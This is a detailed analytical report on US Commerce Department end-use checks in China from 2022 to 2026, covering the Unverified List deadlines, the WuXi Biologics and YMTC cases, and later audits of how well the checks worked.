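Chinese officials often denied or postponed visits because of Covid-19 controls or conflicting schedules, according to an unnamed source cited in *Tech war*, a November 2022 South China Morning Post article by Che. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that many Chinese companies told BIS their government's policies prevented them from completing the checks.

When BIS explained its new policy, it described host governments that left requests unanswered, took steps to prevent scheduling, or refused to schedule visits in good time. It called sustained and deliberate prevention of a check contrary to American national security, and it did not mention the pandemic. Former BIS officials said MOFCOM had a history of stymieing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Lawyers who advised companies in China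 described getting the ministry to take part in a check as "challenging to say the least," according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls*.

Covid-19 disrupted at least one inspection, which WuXi Biologics had expected in April 2022. But it is unlikely to explain the whole halt, because China still had strict Covid-19 controls in November 2022, when, according to Che's source, the BIS officers at the Beijing embassy suddenly became busy. By then, refusing checks had more serious consequences.

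### WuXi Biologics

BIS first responded by adding 33 parties, all in China, to its existing Unverified List on February 8, 2022. It gave the same general explanation as it had for the 2019 additions, with no further detail (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The parties included universities, aerospace and electronics suppliers, and publicly traded companies. China's commerce ministry told Washington to correct its "wrongdoings" and return to cooperation, Rappler reported.

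Two of the 33 were subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, in Wuxi and Shanghai. The company develops and manufactures biological drugs for other firms, and it made ingredients for AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. It had been importing a type of filter and controllers for bioreactors, the vessels in which drug makers grow cells. The United States controls exports of both because they can also help produce biological weapons.

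In Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement*, the company said it had bought these items with Commerce's approval for ten years and had never resold them. Commerce normally verified their use on site but had not completed the process for two years because of the pandemic. The company said it would welcome an inspection at any time.

Wuxi Biologics' shares fell by as much as 32 percent on the first day before trading stopped, according to Yicai Global's *Wuxi Biologics Halts Trading After Shares Plunge by Record 32%*. By the end of the week, the company had lost nearly HK$100 billion ($13 billion) in market value, BioCentury (2022) reported.

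The effect on supplies was tiny by comparison. WuXi Biologics had needed the controlled equipment to build its plants in Wuxi and Shanghai, which were already finished. In June it said the listing had not significantly affected its operations. The company had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but its explanation is plausible, and BIS had not accused it of anything. Investors may have feared worse restrictions would follow, or confused the Unverified List with the Entity List, a mistake the company's statement tried to correct.

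Chris Chen, the chief executive, told BioCentury he expected the listing to last no more than a couple of months. The company tried to get off the list before an inspection, but neither subsidiary came off until officials had visited.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 8 | BIS lists both subsidiaries |
| April | The company expects an inspection, but Covid-19 disrupts it |
| June | Commerce officials inspect the Wuxi subsidiary, in coordination with MOFCOM |
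| October 7 | BIS removes the Wuxi subsidiary from the list |
| December 16 | BIS removes the Shanghai subsidiary, after a separate inspection |

The inspection and removal dates come from the company's announcements (WuXi Biologics (2022) for Wuxi and WuXi Biologics (2022) for Shanghai). MOFCOM and BIS both contributed to the delay. BIS took about four months after the June visit to remove the Wuxi subsidiary, and in July the company was still waiting for final confirmation of the result, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified'*.

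The case also complicates the official account that China yielded only after October. MOFCOM agreed to the June visit when the worst the company faced was staying on the Unverified List. The ministry may have been especially willing to help a prominent company that had just lost billions of dollars. But the list was slow to produce results, since only seven of the 33 parties came off on October 7, eight months after BIS added them.

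### A new ground for the Entity List

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It also released a shorter rule on end-use checks, and Axelrod issued a memorandum on how his staff would apply the rule.

The shorter rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), closed a gap in the Entity List criteria. Until then, a company could be added to that list for obstructing a check only if its own conduct, such as lying or stalling, had made the check fail. If a ministry never scheduled the visit, the most severe consequence the factory faced for that was being placed on the Unverified List.

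BIS added a second kind of obstruction, in section 744.11(b)(4)(ii) of the EAR, which needs no misconduct by the company. It has three elements:

- The company is already on the Unverified List.
- The host government has shown a "sustained lack of cooperation" in scheduling and facilitating the check.
- The End-User Review Committee is concerned enough to believe that reviewing sales to the company in advance, and possibly restricting or refusing them, would help BIS prevent violations.

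Under the new text, a company may pose a significant risk of acting against American interests because of circumstances "outside of its own control," such as a government's refusal to allow a check. BIS also added "at significant risk" to the section's heading. It made these changes without inviting public comment, which the law did not require.

### Two periods of 60 days

The regulation does not define "sustained," but Axelrod's memorandum, *Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks*, sets deadlines. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) describes them. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS requesting it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government's obstruction continues for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company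 to the Entity List.

BIS can extend either deadline if it decides that extenuating circumstances justify the government's failure. Axelrod expected such cases to be "rare," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). After a check with a favorable result, BIS starts the process of removing the company.

| Time | What happens if there is still no check | Who decides |
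|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | BIS asks the host government to arrange a check | BIS |
| Day 60 | BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List | BIS, which may extend the deadline |
| Day of the listing | The restrictions on unverified parties begin, and so does the second period of 60 days | BIS |
| 60 days after the listing | BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List | BIS, which may extend the deadline |
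| No fixed date | The committee votes on whether to add the company to the Entity List | A majority of the End-User Review Committee |

Akin Gump calculated that a company on neither list could reach the Entity List in just over four months at the fastest. It would take longer if BIS needed time to prepare the first listing or the committee needed time to deliberate. For companies already on the Unverified List because of their government, the second 60-day period began on October 7, so their deadline was December 6.

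According to Axelrod, the first 60-day period starts when BIS makes its request to the government, so a company could lose part of that time before it knew about the request. Akin Gump advised companies that received a request to act quickly. It also urged businesses to find ways to learn about requests made to their trading partners, who might otherwise be added to a list with little warning.

### Where the committee still has a choice

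Officials described the policy in different ways. In October 2022, Axelrod said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "will add parties to the Unverified List" when a government blocks timely checks, and to the Entity List "if the delay is extreme enough." *Export Enforcement*, the bureau's annual summary, said the policy "moves parties" from one list to the next. In May 2023, Axelrod told the Senate that BIS "may" place a company on each list.

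*BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, more exactly describes the process as "automatic consideration." Under its own policy, BIS must open a case when a deadline passes unless it grants an extension. BIS decides the first case itself, but the second goes to the End-User Review Committee, which can decline to list the company no matter how many days have passed. BIS can also change or suspend the 60-day periods without amending the EAR, because they are set in a memorandum and not in the regulation.

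Commerce chairs the five-department committee, and every department except Treasury always takes part. The committee adds a company by majority vote, so three votes are enough with or without Treasury. It needs a unanimous vote to remove a company or change the terms of its listing. A case can go to a higher body, whose decision replaces the committee's. The voting rules were still the same in September 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

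These rules make the second deadline much more dangerous to a company than the first. BIS must remove a company from the Unverified List once it has verified that company. But if MOFCOM allows the visit a month too late and the company is already on the Entity List, a favorable visit only gives BIS a reason to propose removal, which any one department can block.

The committee can make the listing less severe, because each entry on the Entity List states which goods need a license and how BIS will review applications. Under the October rule, the committee could still require licenses for a company it knows nothing bad about but have BIS judge each application on its merits, instead of applying a presumption of denial.

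### Thirty-one more names

BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on the same day. They included ShanghaiTech University, the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, a power-line builder in Lishui, several makers of lasers and optics, and a subsidiary of Naura, China's leading maker of chipmaking equipment.

BIS again gave one general explanation for all the companies it listed. This vagueness had been a nuisance before October, but now it could keep a company from knowing whether it faced a deadline. The second 60-day period applied only to companies listed because of their government, and not, for example, to a company that BIS had failed to find at its registered address. The law firms Akin Gump and Torres Trade Law both pointed out that BIS had not said which companies were in which group. Export Compliance Daily took the deadline to cover everyone on the list, and the JunHe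 lawyers 闫 and 马 strongly advised listed companies to cooperate promptly with a check.

The best-known addition was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned company in Wuhan and China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner had lobbied BIS for years to put YMTC on the Entity List, citing the company's extensive links with the Chinese government and military. Other lawmakers had criticized YMTC's business with Apple.

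A missed check could lead to YMTC being added to the Entity List, which members of Congress already wanted for other reasons. The company therefore had reason to doubt that allowing a check would be enough to protect it. BIS announced in December that it was adding YMTC to the list (Coyle 2022, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*).

### Punishing a company for its government

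The policy can cut off a company that has done nothing wrong but cannot comply, as could have happened to WuXi Biologics. If the October deadlines had applied when BIS listed its two subsidiaries on February 8, the second period would have ended on April 9. The Wuxi inspection took place in June, and in October the company was still trying to schedule the one in Shanghai. Without an extension, BIS would have started the process of adding both subsidiaries to the Entity List, though it later found both legitimate.

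A lockdown might well have counted as an extenuating circumstance, but BIS would have decided whether it did. The company would have needed BIS to believe MOFCOM, which BIS had reason to suspect was using the pandemic as an excuse.

China's public statements were broader than this objection. 闫 and 马 reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "technology hegemony" and of using its technical strength to hold back developing countries. They also cited Bai Ming, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute, who told the Global Times that the new additions were part of a "systematic" effort to suppress China because they included research institutions as well as manufacturers. Beijing called the chip controls "bullying." None of these statements explains why the ministry had not scheduled the visits.

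BIS answered the objection in the rule. It argued that end-use checks reduce the risk that a buyer will divert goods, and that this protection is lost when a check does not happen, whoever prevented it. Even if the company is blameless, BIS cannot tell whether the company is obeying the rules. BIS already applied this reasoning to individual sales. Under its licensing rules, when a host government prevents a pre-license check, BIS will take that into account in deciding on the application (Bureau of Industry and Security).

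If a government could block checks without consequences for the buyer, a company that was diverting goods would be safest in a country that never admitted inspectors. BIS would also have a hard time proving the company's guilt, because the government had blocked the visit that might have produced the evidence.

The argument is weaker as a reason for the harshest treatment. When a ministry turns down nearly every request for two years, its refusal to let officers visit one laboratory reveals almost nothing about that laboratory. The committee usually has more to go on when a company obstructs a check itself. In September 2025 it listed AR Sales, an Indian company, and Dentun Elektronik, a Turkish one, for evasive conduct that had obstructed checks, and it had also determined that both had diverted American goods to Russia or tried to. Knowing little about a buyer is a good reason to review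 each sale before it goes ahead, but a much weaker reason to presume that every sale should be refused.

BIS also wanted the policy to help its officers gain access to companies. Its annual summary for 2022 presented the policy as a way to "facilitate end-use checks." The second deadline gave unverified companies a much stronger reason to press their ministry for a visit. That pressure works only if innocent companies are also at risk, because a company with something to hide would rather avoid an inspection.

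The policy applies to every country, and BIS carried out the threat against Russia. Kurland said BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List within about a year. Sweeping American controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russia off from most of the goods at stake, so Moscow had little to lose by refusing checks, while China was still buying American goods.

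## China readmits the inspectors, 2022–2024

American officers visited Chinese companies besides WuXi Biologics before the two-step policy began in October 2022. At the end of June, a Commerce Department official told an export control conference in Washington that an officer might go on from Wuxi to Anhui province within weeks if new Covid-19 outbreaks did not interfere (Freifeld 2022, *Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list*). The Anhui visits evidently took place, because at least four of the nine Chinese parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cleared on October 7 were there.

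After BIS announced the policy, also on October 7, the visits became much more frequent.

### From a few visits to more than 130

By November, Chinese organizations were themselves asking US officials for checks. A source cited in Che Pan's *Tweak to US export control rules forces Chinese entities to cooperate* said the 60-day limit had made the checks far more urgent for them. US officials had held first talks with Naura, the equipment maker whose subsidiary BIS had just listed. An officer was about to visit Wuhan, home to three of the 31 organizations that BIS had added in October.

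In December, BIS cleared one of the three Wuhan organizations, the photonics company Wuhan Juhere. The same day, it added another, the chipmaker YMTC, to the Entity List. The third, the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, was not in either of the next two groups of Chinese parties that BIS cleared.

Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said on December 6 that "we are seeing better behavior" and that MOFCOM had been more forthcoming. That day, the second deadline expired for companies that BIS had listed in October because their government had prevented checks. Estevez would not say whether BIS had checked any particular company. He was cautious about how long the improvement would last because BIS had seen similar changes in attitude before, Export Compliance Daily reported.

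The renewed access lasted at least through the following year. In May 2023, Axelrod told the Senate that BIS had completed over 90 checks in China in the seven months since the policy began. In December, he told a House subcommittee that the total for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, was over 130. He called this an all-time high for China and said it had eliminated a backlog of more than two years.

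The pace seems to have been fairly steady, at around ten checks a month. If the two officers in Beijing made all the visits, each made more than one a week. BIS completed a record number of checks worldwide that year, over 1,500, and nearly 9 percent of them were in China.

These figures count completed visits. Axelrod did not say how many ended with a favorable rating, or how many were pre-license checks rather than post-shipment verifications.

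### Who came off the list

BIS published the names of the Chinese parties it cleared, which makes the removals easier to follow than the visits.

| In force from | Chinese parties added to the Unverified List | Chinese parties removed after a check |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | 31 | 9 |
| December 16, 2022 | – | 26 |
| March 2023 | 14 | – |
| August 22, 2023 | – | 27 |
| December 2023 | 13 | 4 |

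The 26 parties in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) included ShanghaiTech University, Naura's subsidiary, the engine maker Guangxi Yuchai and the second WuXi Biologics subsidiary. Eleven of them had been on the list for only ten weeks.

BIS announced the removals as a reward for cooperation, but gave the number as 25. It left Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines, out of the count because it was adding that company to the Entity List the same day. By the same logic, BIS should probably also have left out the Center for High Pressure Science, which stayed on the Entity List.

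According to the Federal Register, BIS removed another 33 parties from the Unverified List in August 2023 after verifying them. Of these, 27 were in China, two in Pakistan and one each in Indonesia, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese parties included Hunan University, Nanchang University, a food control center in Dandong and the power-line builder from Lishui.

BIS announced these removals on August 21. The next day, MOFCOM announced that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would visit China from August 27 to 30 at its minister's invitation, according to The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023). Experts cited in Global Times' *US Commerce Department lifts 27 Chinese entities from ‘Unverified List’* (2023) took the removals as a sign that Washington wanted to engage with China and resolve trade problems. In Beijing, Raimondo called a stable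 economic relationship "profoundly important," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo visiting China*.

BIS attributed the removals to successful checks and did not mention the commerce secretary's visit, but both could have played a part. BIS decides when to publish a removal. It had completed more than 90 checks in China by the end of May, yet it appears to have removed no Chinese party from the list between December and August. It then removed 27 in the week before the secretary flew to Beijing. The timing looks deliberate, although some of the checks may not have finished until that summer.

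BIS removed 53 Chinese parties from the Unverified List in December 2022 and August 2023 combined, and made more than 130 checks in roughly the same period. This suggests that most of the checks were on companies that were not on the list, or on listed companies that did not pass.

### Sixty-three additions

BIS kept adding parties to the Unverified List while it was clearing others. Kurland (2024) told the Senate in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that BIS had added 63 parties in 2023, including 31 in China that were listed because checks had not been scheduled in time.

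Kurland was almost certainly referring to the fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2022. BIS added 31 parties that October and 32 the following March, for a total of 63, while the March and December additions in calendar year 2023 come to only 45. The 31 Chinese parties are therefore the ones BIS listed on the day it announced the policy. They were left over from the period when China was blocking checks, so they don't show that China refused 31 more checks after it started cooperating.

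The other 32 were in eleven countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 32 Entities In Eleven Countries To Unverified List* (2023). Fourteen were in China, five in the United Arab Emirates, four in Turkey and two in Germany. BIS said it did not intend the list as a sanction against any particular country, and it again gave only general possible reasons for the listings. If Kurland's breakdown is exact, the 14 Chinese parties were listed for reasons other than late scheduling, such as a missing company or goods the buyer could not account for.

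In December 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 more parties, all in China, to the Unverified List. *Additions to the Unverified List* (2023) again did not explain the individual cases. An officer might plausibly have failed to find one of the parties, a trading company whose address was a single room in Ningbo, but would have had little trouble finding another, whose factory was in a Foxconn industrial park in Nanning. Four days earlier, BIS had removed four other Chinese parties from the list (*Removals From the Unverified List*, 2023).

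Kurland's remark also suggests that all 31 faced the second deadline, if BIS listed all of them because of late scheduling.

| What had happened to the 31 by late August 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cleared in December 2022 | 11 |
| Cleared in August 2023 | 11 |
| Moved to the Entity List (YMTC) | 1 |
| Not cleared in either group | 8 |

The eight include a laser company in Ningbo, a telecommunications company in Chongqing and the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products. More than eight months after their deadline, BIS had not announced a successful check or a move to the Entity List for any of them. The second deadline therefore did not lead automatically to the Entity List. BIS may have granted extensions because MOFCOM was working through the backlog, officers may have made visits that did not settle their doubts, or the End-User Review Committee may have declined to act.

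### Why YMTC went on the Entity List

YMTC's addition to the Entity List took effect on December 16, 2022, ten days after the deadline, but it was not a use of the new policy. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was listing YMTC for "reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check."

The government cited a risk of diversion, saying it had information that YMTC might supply companies already on the Entity List, including the telecommunications company Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. It listed YMTC's Japanese subsidiary and a company in Hefei for the same reason. All three entries covered every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that license applications would be denied.

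A successful check would not have answered this charge. An officer at YMTC's plant could confirm that American machines were there and were making memory chips. But in its announcement *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was concerned about where the companies' own products might go after they left the factory.

BIS took Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment off the Unverified List because it had verified that the company was a legitimate and reliable user of American goods. On the same day, the committee put the company on the Entity List for acquiring American goods, or trying to, in support of China's military modernization. The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless "legitimate" means only that the company was what it claimed to be and that its goods were where they should have been. Other Chinese companies could see that a company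 that passed a check and left the Unverified List could still be put on the Entity List.

BIS does not appear to have moved any Chinese company to the Entity List solely because of a blocked check, at least through January 2024. In the December 2022 rules, it used this new ground for listing only against Russian parties. When Axelrod and Kurland defended the policy before Congress a year later, both had good reason to mention a Chinese example, but Kurland mentioned only Russian companies and Axelrod mentioned no such moves.

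### Nine Russian organizations

The nine parties that BIS did move for this reason included the far eastern branch of Russia's state port company, a microelectronics firm outside Moscow and a business security school. Their listings took effect on December 16, the same day as YMTC's. BIS wrote that Russia had prevented checks for 60 days or longer and that this created "an unacceptable risk of diversion or misuse."

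Kurland said BIS had moved every unverified Russian company to the Entity List, but at least two were already on it before the new policy existed. The government added Radiofizika and Voentelecom in June 2022, four months before the policy, and BIS removed their old Unverified List entries in August 2023.

Axelrod presented the December decisions as the same policy applied to both countries. He said Chinese companies came off the list because their government had cooperated, while Russian ones faced "real consequences" because theirs had not. The committee added the nine Russian parties to the Entity List ten days after the deadline, but left the eight uncleared Chinese companies on the milder Unverified List for months. The rule required a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government, and by December BIS could still allege that of Russia but would have found it harder to allege of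 China than before.

### When admitting an inspector is worth it

Russia and China faced the same threat and responded differently. A simple condition can explain why. A government has reason to admit an inspector when

p × L > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the chance that the company will be put on the Entity List if the check does not happen. L is the loss the listing would cause, weighted by how much the government cares about it. C is the harm from allowing the visit, including the affront to sovereignty, the risk to trade secrets and the chance that the officer will find a violation.

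Suppose MOFCOM values the loss of American supplies to a laser maker at 100 and the cost of a visit at 10. It should then admit the officer if it thinks the chance of a listing is above 10 percent. If the loss is only 5, it should refuse even when the listing is certain. (These numbers are invented.)

Russia was close to the second case. Earlier export controls, including the policy of denial that BIS applied to the nine listed parties, had already made L small. Receiving American officers during the war in Ukraine would also have been very damaging politically. Moscow could therefore prefer to refuse even if it fully believed the threat.

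China had much more to lose because it was still buying American instruments, parts and materials. The new policy made a blocked check more harmful, and the published deadlines made that harm more likely. A general refusal had also become especially damaging, because MOFCOM would have put dozens of organizations at risk at once. They could lobby both the ministry and the American embassy for a visit.

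The condition should count only how much a refusal adds to the chance of a listing, because the US government may list a company even if the check goes ahead. Suppose MOFCOM thought YMTC had a 90 percent chance of ending up on the Entity List with the visit and a 95 percent chance without it. Refusal would add only 5 percentage points. With the same loss of 100 from a listing, refusal would add an expected loss of 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from the visit. The threat therefore works best on companies that Washington has no other reason to punish.

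The threat of being put on the Entity List also stops working once the United States has carried it out. After December 16, MOFCOM could no longer keep YMTC or Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment off the list by arranging a visit, although a visit might still have helped with a later request for removal. Each time the United States lists a Chinese company for a reason other than a blocked check, it gives up some of its leverage over future checks.

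The Russian listings were also weak evidence of what Washington would do to China. Little trade with Russia remained, so listing nine more Russian parties cost American exporters almost nothing, whereas cutting off Chinese universities and manufacturers would lose them customers. MOFCOM could also see that eight of the October companies had passed their deadline without being moved to the Entity List.

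The fit is only weak evidence for the condition, because nobody outside the two governments knows how they estimated these quantities, and with only two countries it is easy to choose values that produce the right answer. But the condition can be tested, because it predicts that China will become less cooperative if it comes to doubt the threat or if its companies come to need less from the United States.

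### Covid-19, diplomacy and the deadline

Covid-19 controls and bad relations with Washington could also have made visits harder for MOFCOM to allow. If so, it might have readmitted inspectors when those conditions improved, even without BIS's threats. Axelrod told Congress that the policy "led directly" to better cooperation, but he had written the policy, and the dates only partly support his claim.

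The pandemic explains much of what happened before October. The Commerce official at the June 2022 conference said China's Covid-19 rules accounted for most of the delay over the previous two years, though there had been some opportunities for checks. BIS's later account was less generous to China. The visits to Wuxi took place in June, the month Shanghai ended its long lockdown. BIS had also listed 33 Chinese parties that February, which Axelrod said at the time should signal to Beijing the importance of scheduling checks. Either the end of the lockdown or the listings could have prompted the June visits.

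The end of Covid-19 restrictions cannot explain the increase that autumn, because China kept its strict controls until early December 2022. BIS listed 11 organizations on October 7 and cleared them on December 16, so their visits almost certainly took place in the ten weeks between, and the controls were in force for nearly all of that time. The WuXi Biologics subsidiary in Shanghai is a twelfth case, since the company was still trying to schedule that inspection in October. MOFCOM could arrange visits during the pandemic when it had a strong enough reason to. The reopening probably made it easier to keep up the pace in 2023.

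The effect of diplomacy is harder to separate from that of the threat. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali on November 14, 2022, and agreed to improve communication, just as the American officers in Beijing were becoming busy. A ministry preparing for that meeting might have approved some visits as a gesture of goodwill.

But China's cooperation did not closely follow the state of US-China relations. It increased in the weeks after the United States imposed its broadest controls yet on chip exports to China, when a ministry acting out of resentment would have refused more visits. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. BIS's total still passed 90 checks by the end of May, though its totals are too coarse to show whether visits paused in February.

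The companies' behavior is better evidence that the threat was the cause. A 60-day deadline would have given Naura an urgent reason to talk to American officials, which a thaw between presidents would not have done by itself.

The threat is therefore the best explanation for the sudden increase in the autumn of 2022, but not for the first visits that June. From early 2023, the threat, the reopening and, by the summer, the preparations for Raimondo's visit all gave MOFCOM reasons to keep admitting inspectors. The dates cannot show how much each contributed.

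## What audits found about the value of the checks, 2023–2026

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS on December 7, 2023, five days before Axelrod told one of the committee's subcommittees about his record year in China. McCaul argued that the bureau could not make meaningful checks in China. He wanted Commerce to renegotiate the 2004 agreement or else restrict exports to China further.

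The agreement is classified, but McCaul's staff described some of its terms in the January 2024 update of the review (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They reported that it allows only one full-time export control officer in China, that BIS has 180 days after a shipment to request a check, compared with up to five years in other countries, and that China must consent to each visit. The 180-day limit resembles the six-month limit in the 1998 terms.

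McCaul's staff also obtained data showing that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit. They thought BIS should ideally visit within 24 hours, before a company could conceal a violation.

Most of this account comes from one critic of BIS. The endnotes cite an essay by Steve Coonen, who had worked for nearly 14 years at the Pentagon office that reviews technology exports. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) reports that Coonen called the agreement "an invitation for diversion" and accused BIS of "rubber-stamping" licenses. He was well placed to know the agreement's terms, but outsiders cannot check his description against its text. The review also refers to two export control officers in China without explaining how that fits with a limit of one. The second may not count as full-time, since the Beijing office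 also covers South Korea.

The staff wrote that officers had made an average of only 55 checks a year in China from 2016 to 2021, when about 4,000 licenses were active. That is about 1.4 percent of active licenses. The first version of the review put the share at less than 0.01 percent, a figure that Xie (2023) repeated for Voice of America in *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*. The January version corrected it to less than 1.5 percent. The average also covers the halt in visits. If officers made no checks in 2020 and 2021, they made about 80 a year in the four years before.

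### More money or better terms

McCaul's review was not binding, as Baker McKenzie pointed out. Commerce could not change the agreement without China, so further restrictions were the only part of his proposal that Washington could carry out alone. Those restrictions would reduce the amount of American technology that needed checking, and would leave MOFCOM with less to lose by refusing the remaining checks.

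Coonen also wanted to give US agencies at least 90 days, instead of 30, to review some proposed sales to China, partly so that officers would have more time for pre-license checks. This change did not depend on new terms. China could still refuse the checks, but BIS would learn of a refusal before the goods left.

BIS replied through Axelrod, who reported more than 130 checks to the subcommittee, over twice the yearly average in McCaul's review. This was a good answer to the complaint about the number of checks but a weaker one to the complaint about advance notice, because a government has 60 days to arrange a visit, which can still give the company weeks of warning.

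Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had blamed BIS's budget, which she said on December 2 was the same as a decade earlier. McCaul and two other House Republicans replied that money alone would not fix the bureau's problems, Xie reported.

A year later, Senate investigators working for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took a position closer to Raimondo's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) showed that the bureau's core budget had barely grown since 2010, adjusted for inflation, while its licensing workload had doubled between 2012 and 2023. BIS officials told the investigators they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more export control officers.

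The lack of money was most obvious in countries that no officer covered. BIS sent pairs of agents from the United States to these countries only every two or three years, and had to find the money elsewhere in its budget. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, its checks aimed at diversion to Russia included five in Armenia and none in Georgia. Four American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021.

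The case for more money is less convincing for visits in mainland China. A pair of traveling agents usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week, so one pair could have made the 130 Chinese checks in about five weeks. These are hurried visits, and arranging them across China would take longer, but the comparison suggests that permission limited the number of Chinese checks more than officers' time did. If the agreement really allows only one full-time officer, Congress could not add more just by paying for them.

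Money could still improve the work done in Washington. A former official told McCaul's staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there. The bureau's main computer systems dated from 2006. The one that tracks investigations and end-use checks did not let staff search a document's text without opening it, and they had to convert Excel files before uploading them. Officials estimated that modernizing the bureau's technology would cost $100 million.

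### One export in 8,000

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reported on June 23, 2026, that BIS had kept poor track of its checks in China. From July 2024 to February 2026, auditors examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share of exports | Exports per verification |
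|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 |

The auditors correctly described these shares as less than 1 percent, but even in the busiest year BIS selected only about one export in 8,000, or about 0.01 percent.

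These percentages make the coverage of sensitive goods look worse than it was, because the auditors counted all exports, including ordinary goods that BIS has no reason to inspect. McCaul's figure of 1.4 percent makes coverage look better than it was, because it compares checks with licenses. According to his staff, nearly 98 percent of the items on the US control list that went to China in 2020 were shipped without a license. The share of controlled goods that BIS checked probably lies between the auditors' percentages and McCaul's.

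### Bad results that led nowhere

Of the 642 verifications, 99 had stayed open in the case system for months or years. These included the 23 that BIS never carried out, which involved goods worth $1.75 million in total. One verification covered goods worth $3,150, and another two covered goods worth $664,000 between them. At the bureau's request, the auditors blacked out the descriptions of the goods, so the public cannot tell whether any were chips.

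BIS failed to close the other 76 checks on time. Half had been open for more than a year, and eight of those had been open for at least two years. The auditors wrote that officers had conducted "most" of the 76, so the number of missed visits may be slightly higher than 23.

The paperwork mattered because BIS acts on a visit only after an analyst has rated it. In 13 of the 76 cases, the result was unfavorable or unverified, but the analyst had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. As a result, BIS could have reviewed their later license applications without extra scrutiny. In five cases, analysts had not opened an investigative lead. BIS took the missing steps after the auditors pointed them out.

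The auditors blamed BIS rather than Chinese obstruction for these failures. They recommended, among other things, that supervisors confirm that analysts had told export control officers to make the visits, which suggests that in some of the 23 cases the officer may never have received the assignment.

BIS had similar trouble with checks aimed at Russia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) reported weaknesses in how BIS chose risky shipments to check, recorded and rated the results, and followed up on possible violations. It covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS agreed with four of its six recommendations. Because the same faults appeared in work that did not depend on MOFCOM, BIS is more likely to have been responsible for them in China too.

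Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, accepted both recommendations of the China audit but objected to its conclusion that the bureau had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls. He said end-use checks were only one part of enforcement and blamed "the last administration's weaknesses." The auditors answered that the checks are the bureau's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods. Kessler's explanation doesn't account for the nearly 16 months of the period the audit covered that fell in President Trump's first term.

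The audit does not show how often China blocked a visit. Most blocked visits are probably among the 543 verifications that BIS had rated and closed, and the auditors did not publish those ratings. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about 25 percent of checks worldwide end in an unfavorable or unverified rating. It has not published a comparable figure for China.

President Trump signed a law requiring Commerce to send two congressional committees an annual report on certain license applications and end-use checks, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Congress could already request this information, but BIS must now provide it without being asked.

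### Verifications during the two-year halt

The auditors' figures and those of Axelrod and Kurland measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The auditors' table shows 230 verifications for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, while Axelrod and Kurland said China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022.

The table combines mainland China with Hong Kong, where BIS has its own officer and MOFCOM's halt may not have applied. The auditors did not say how many verifications were in each place.

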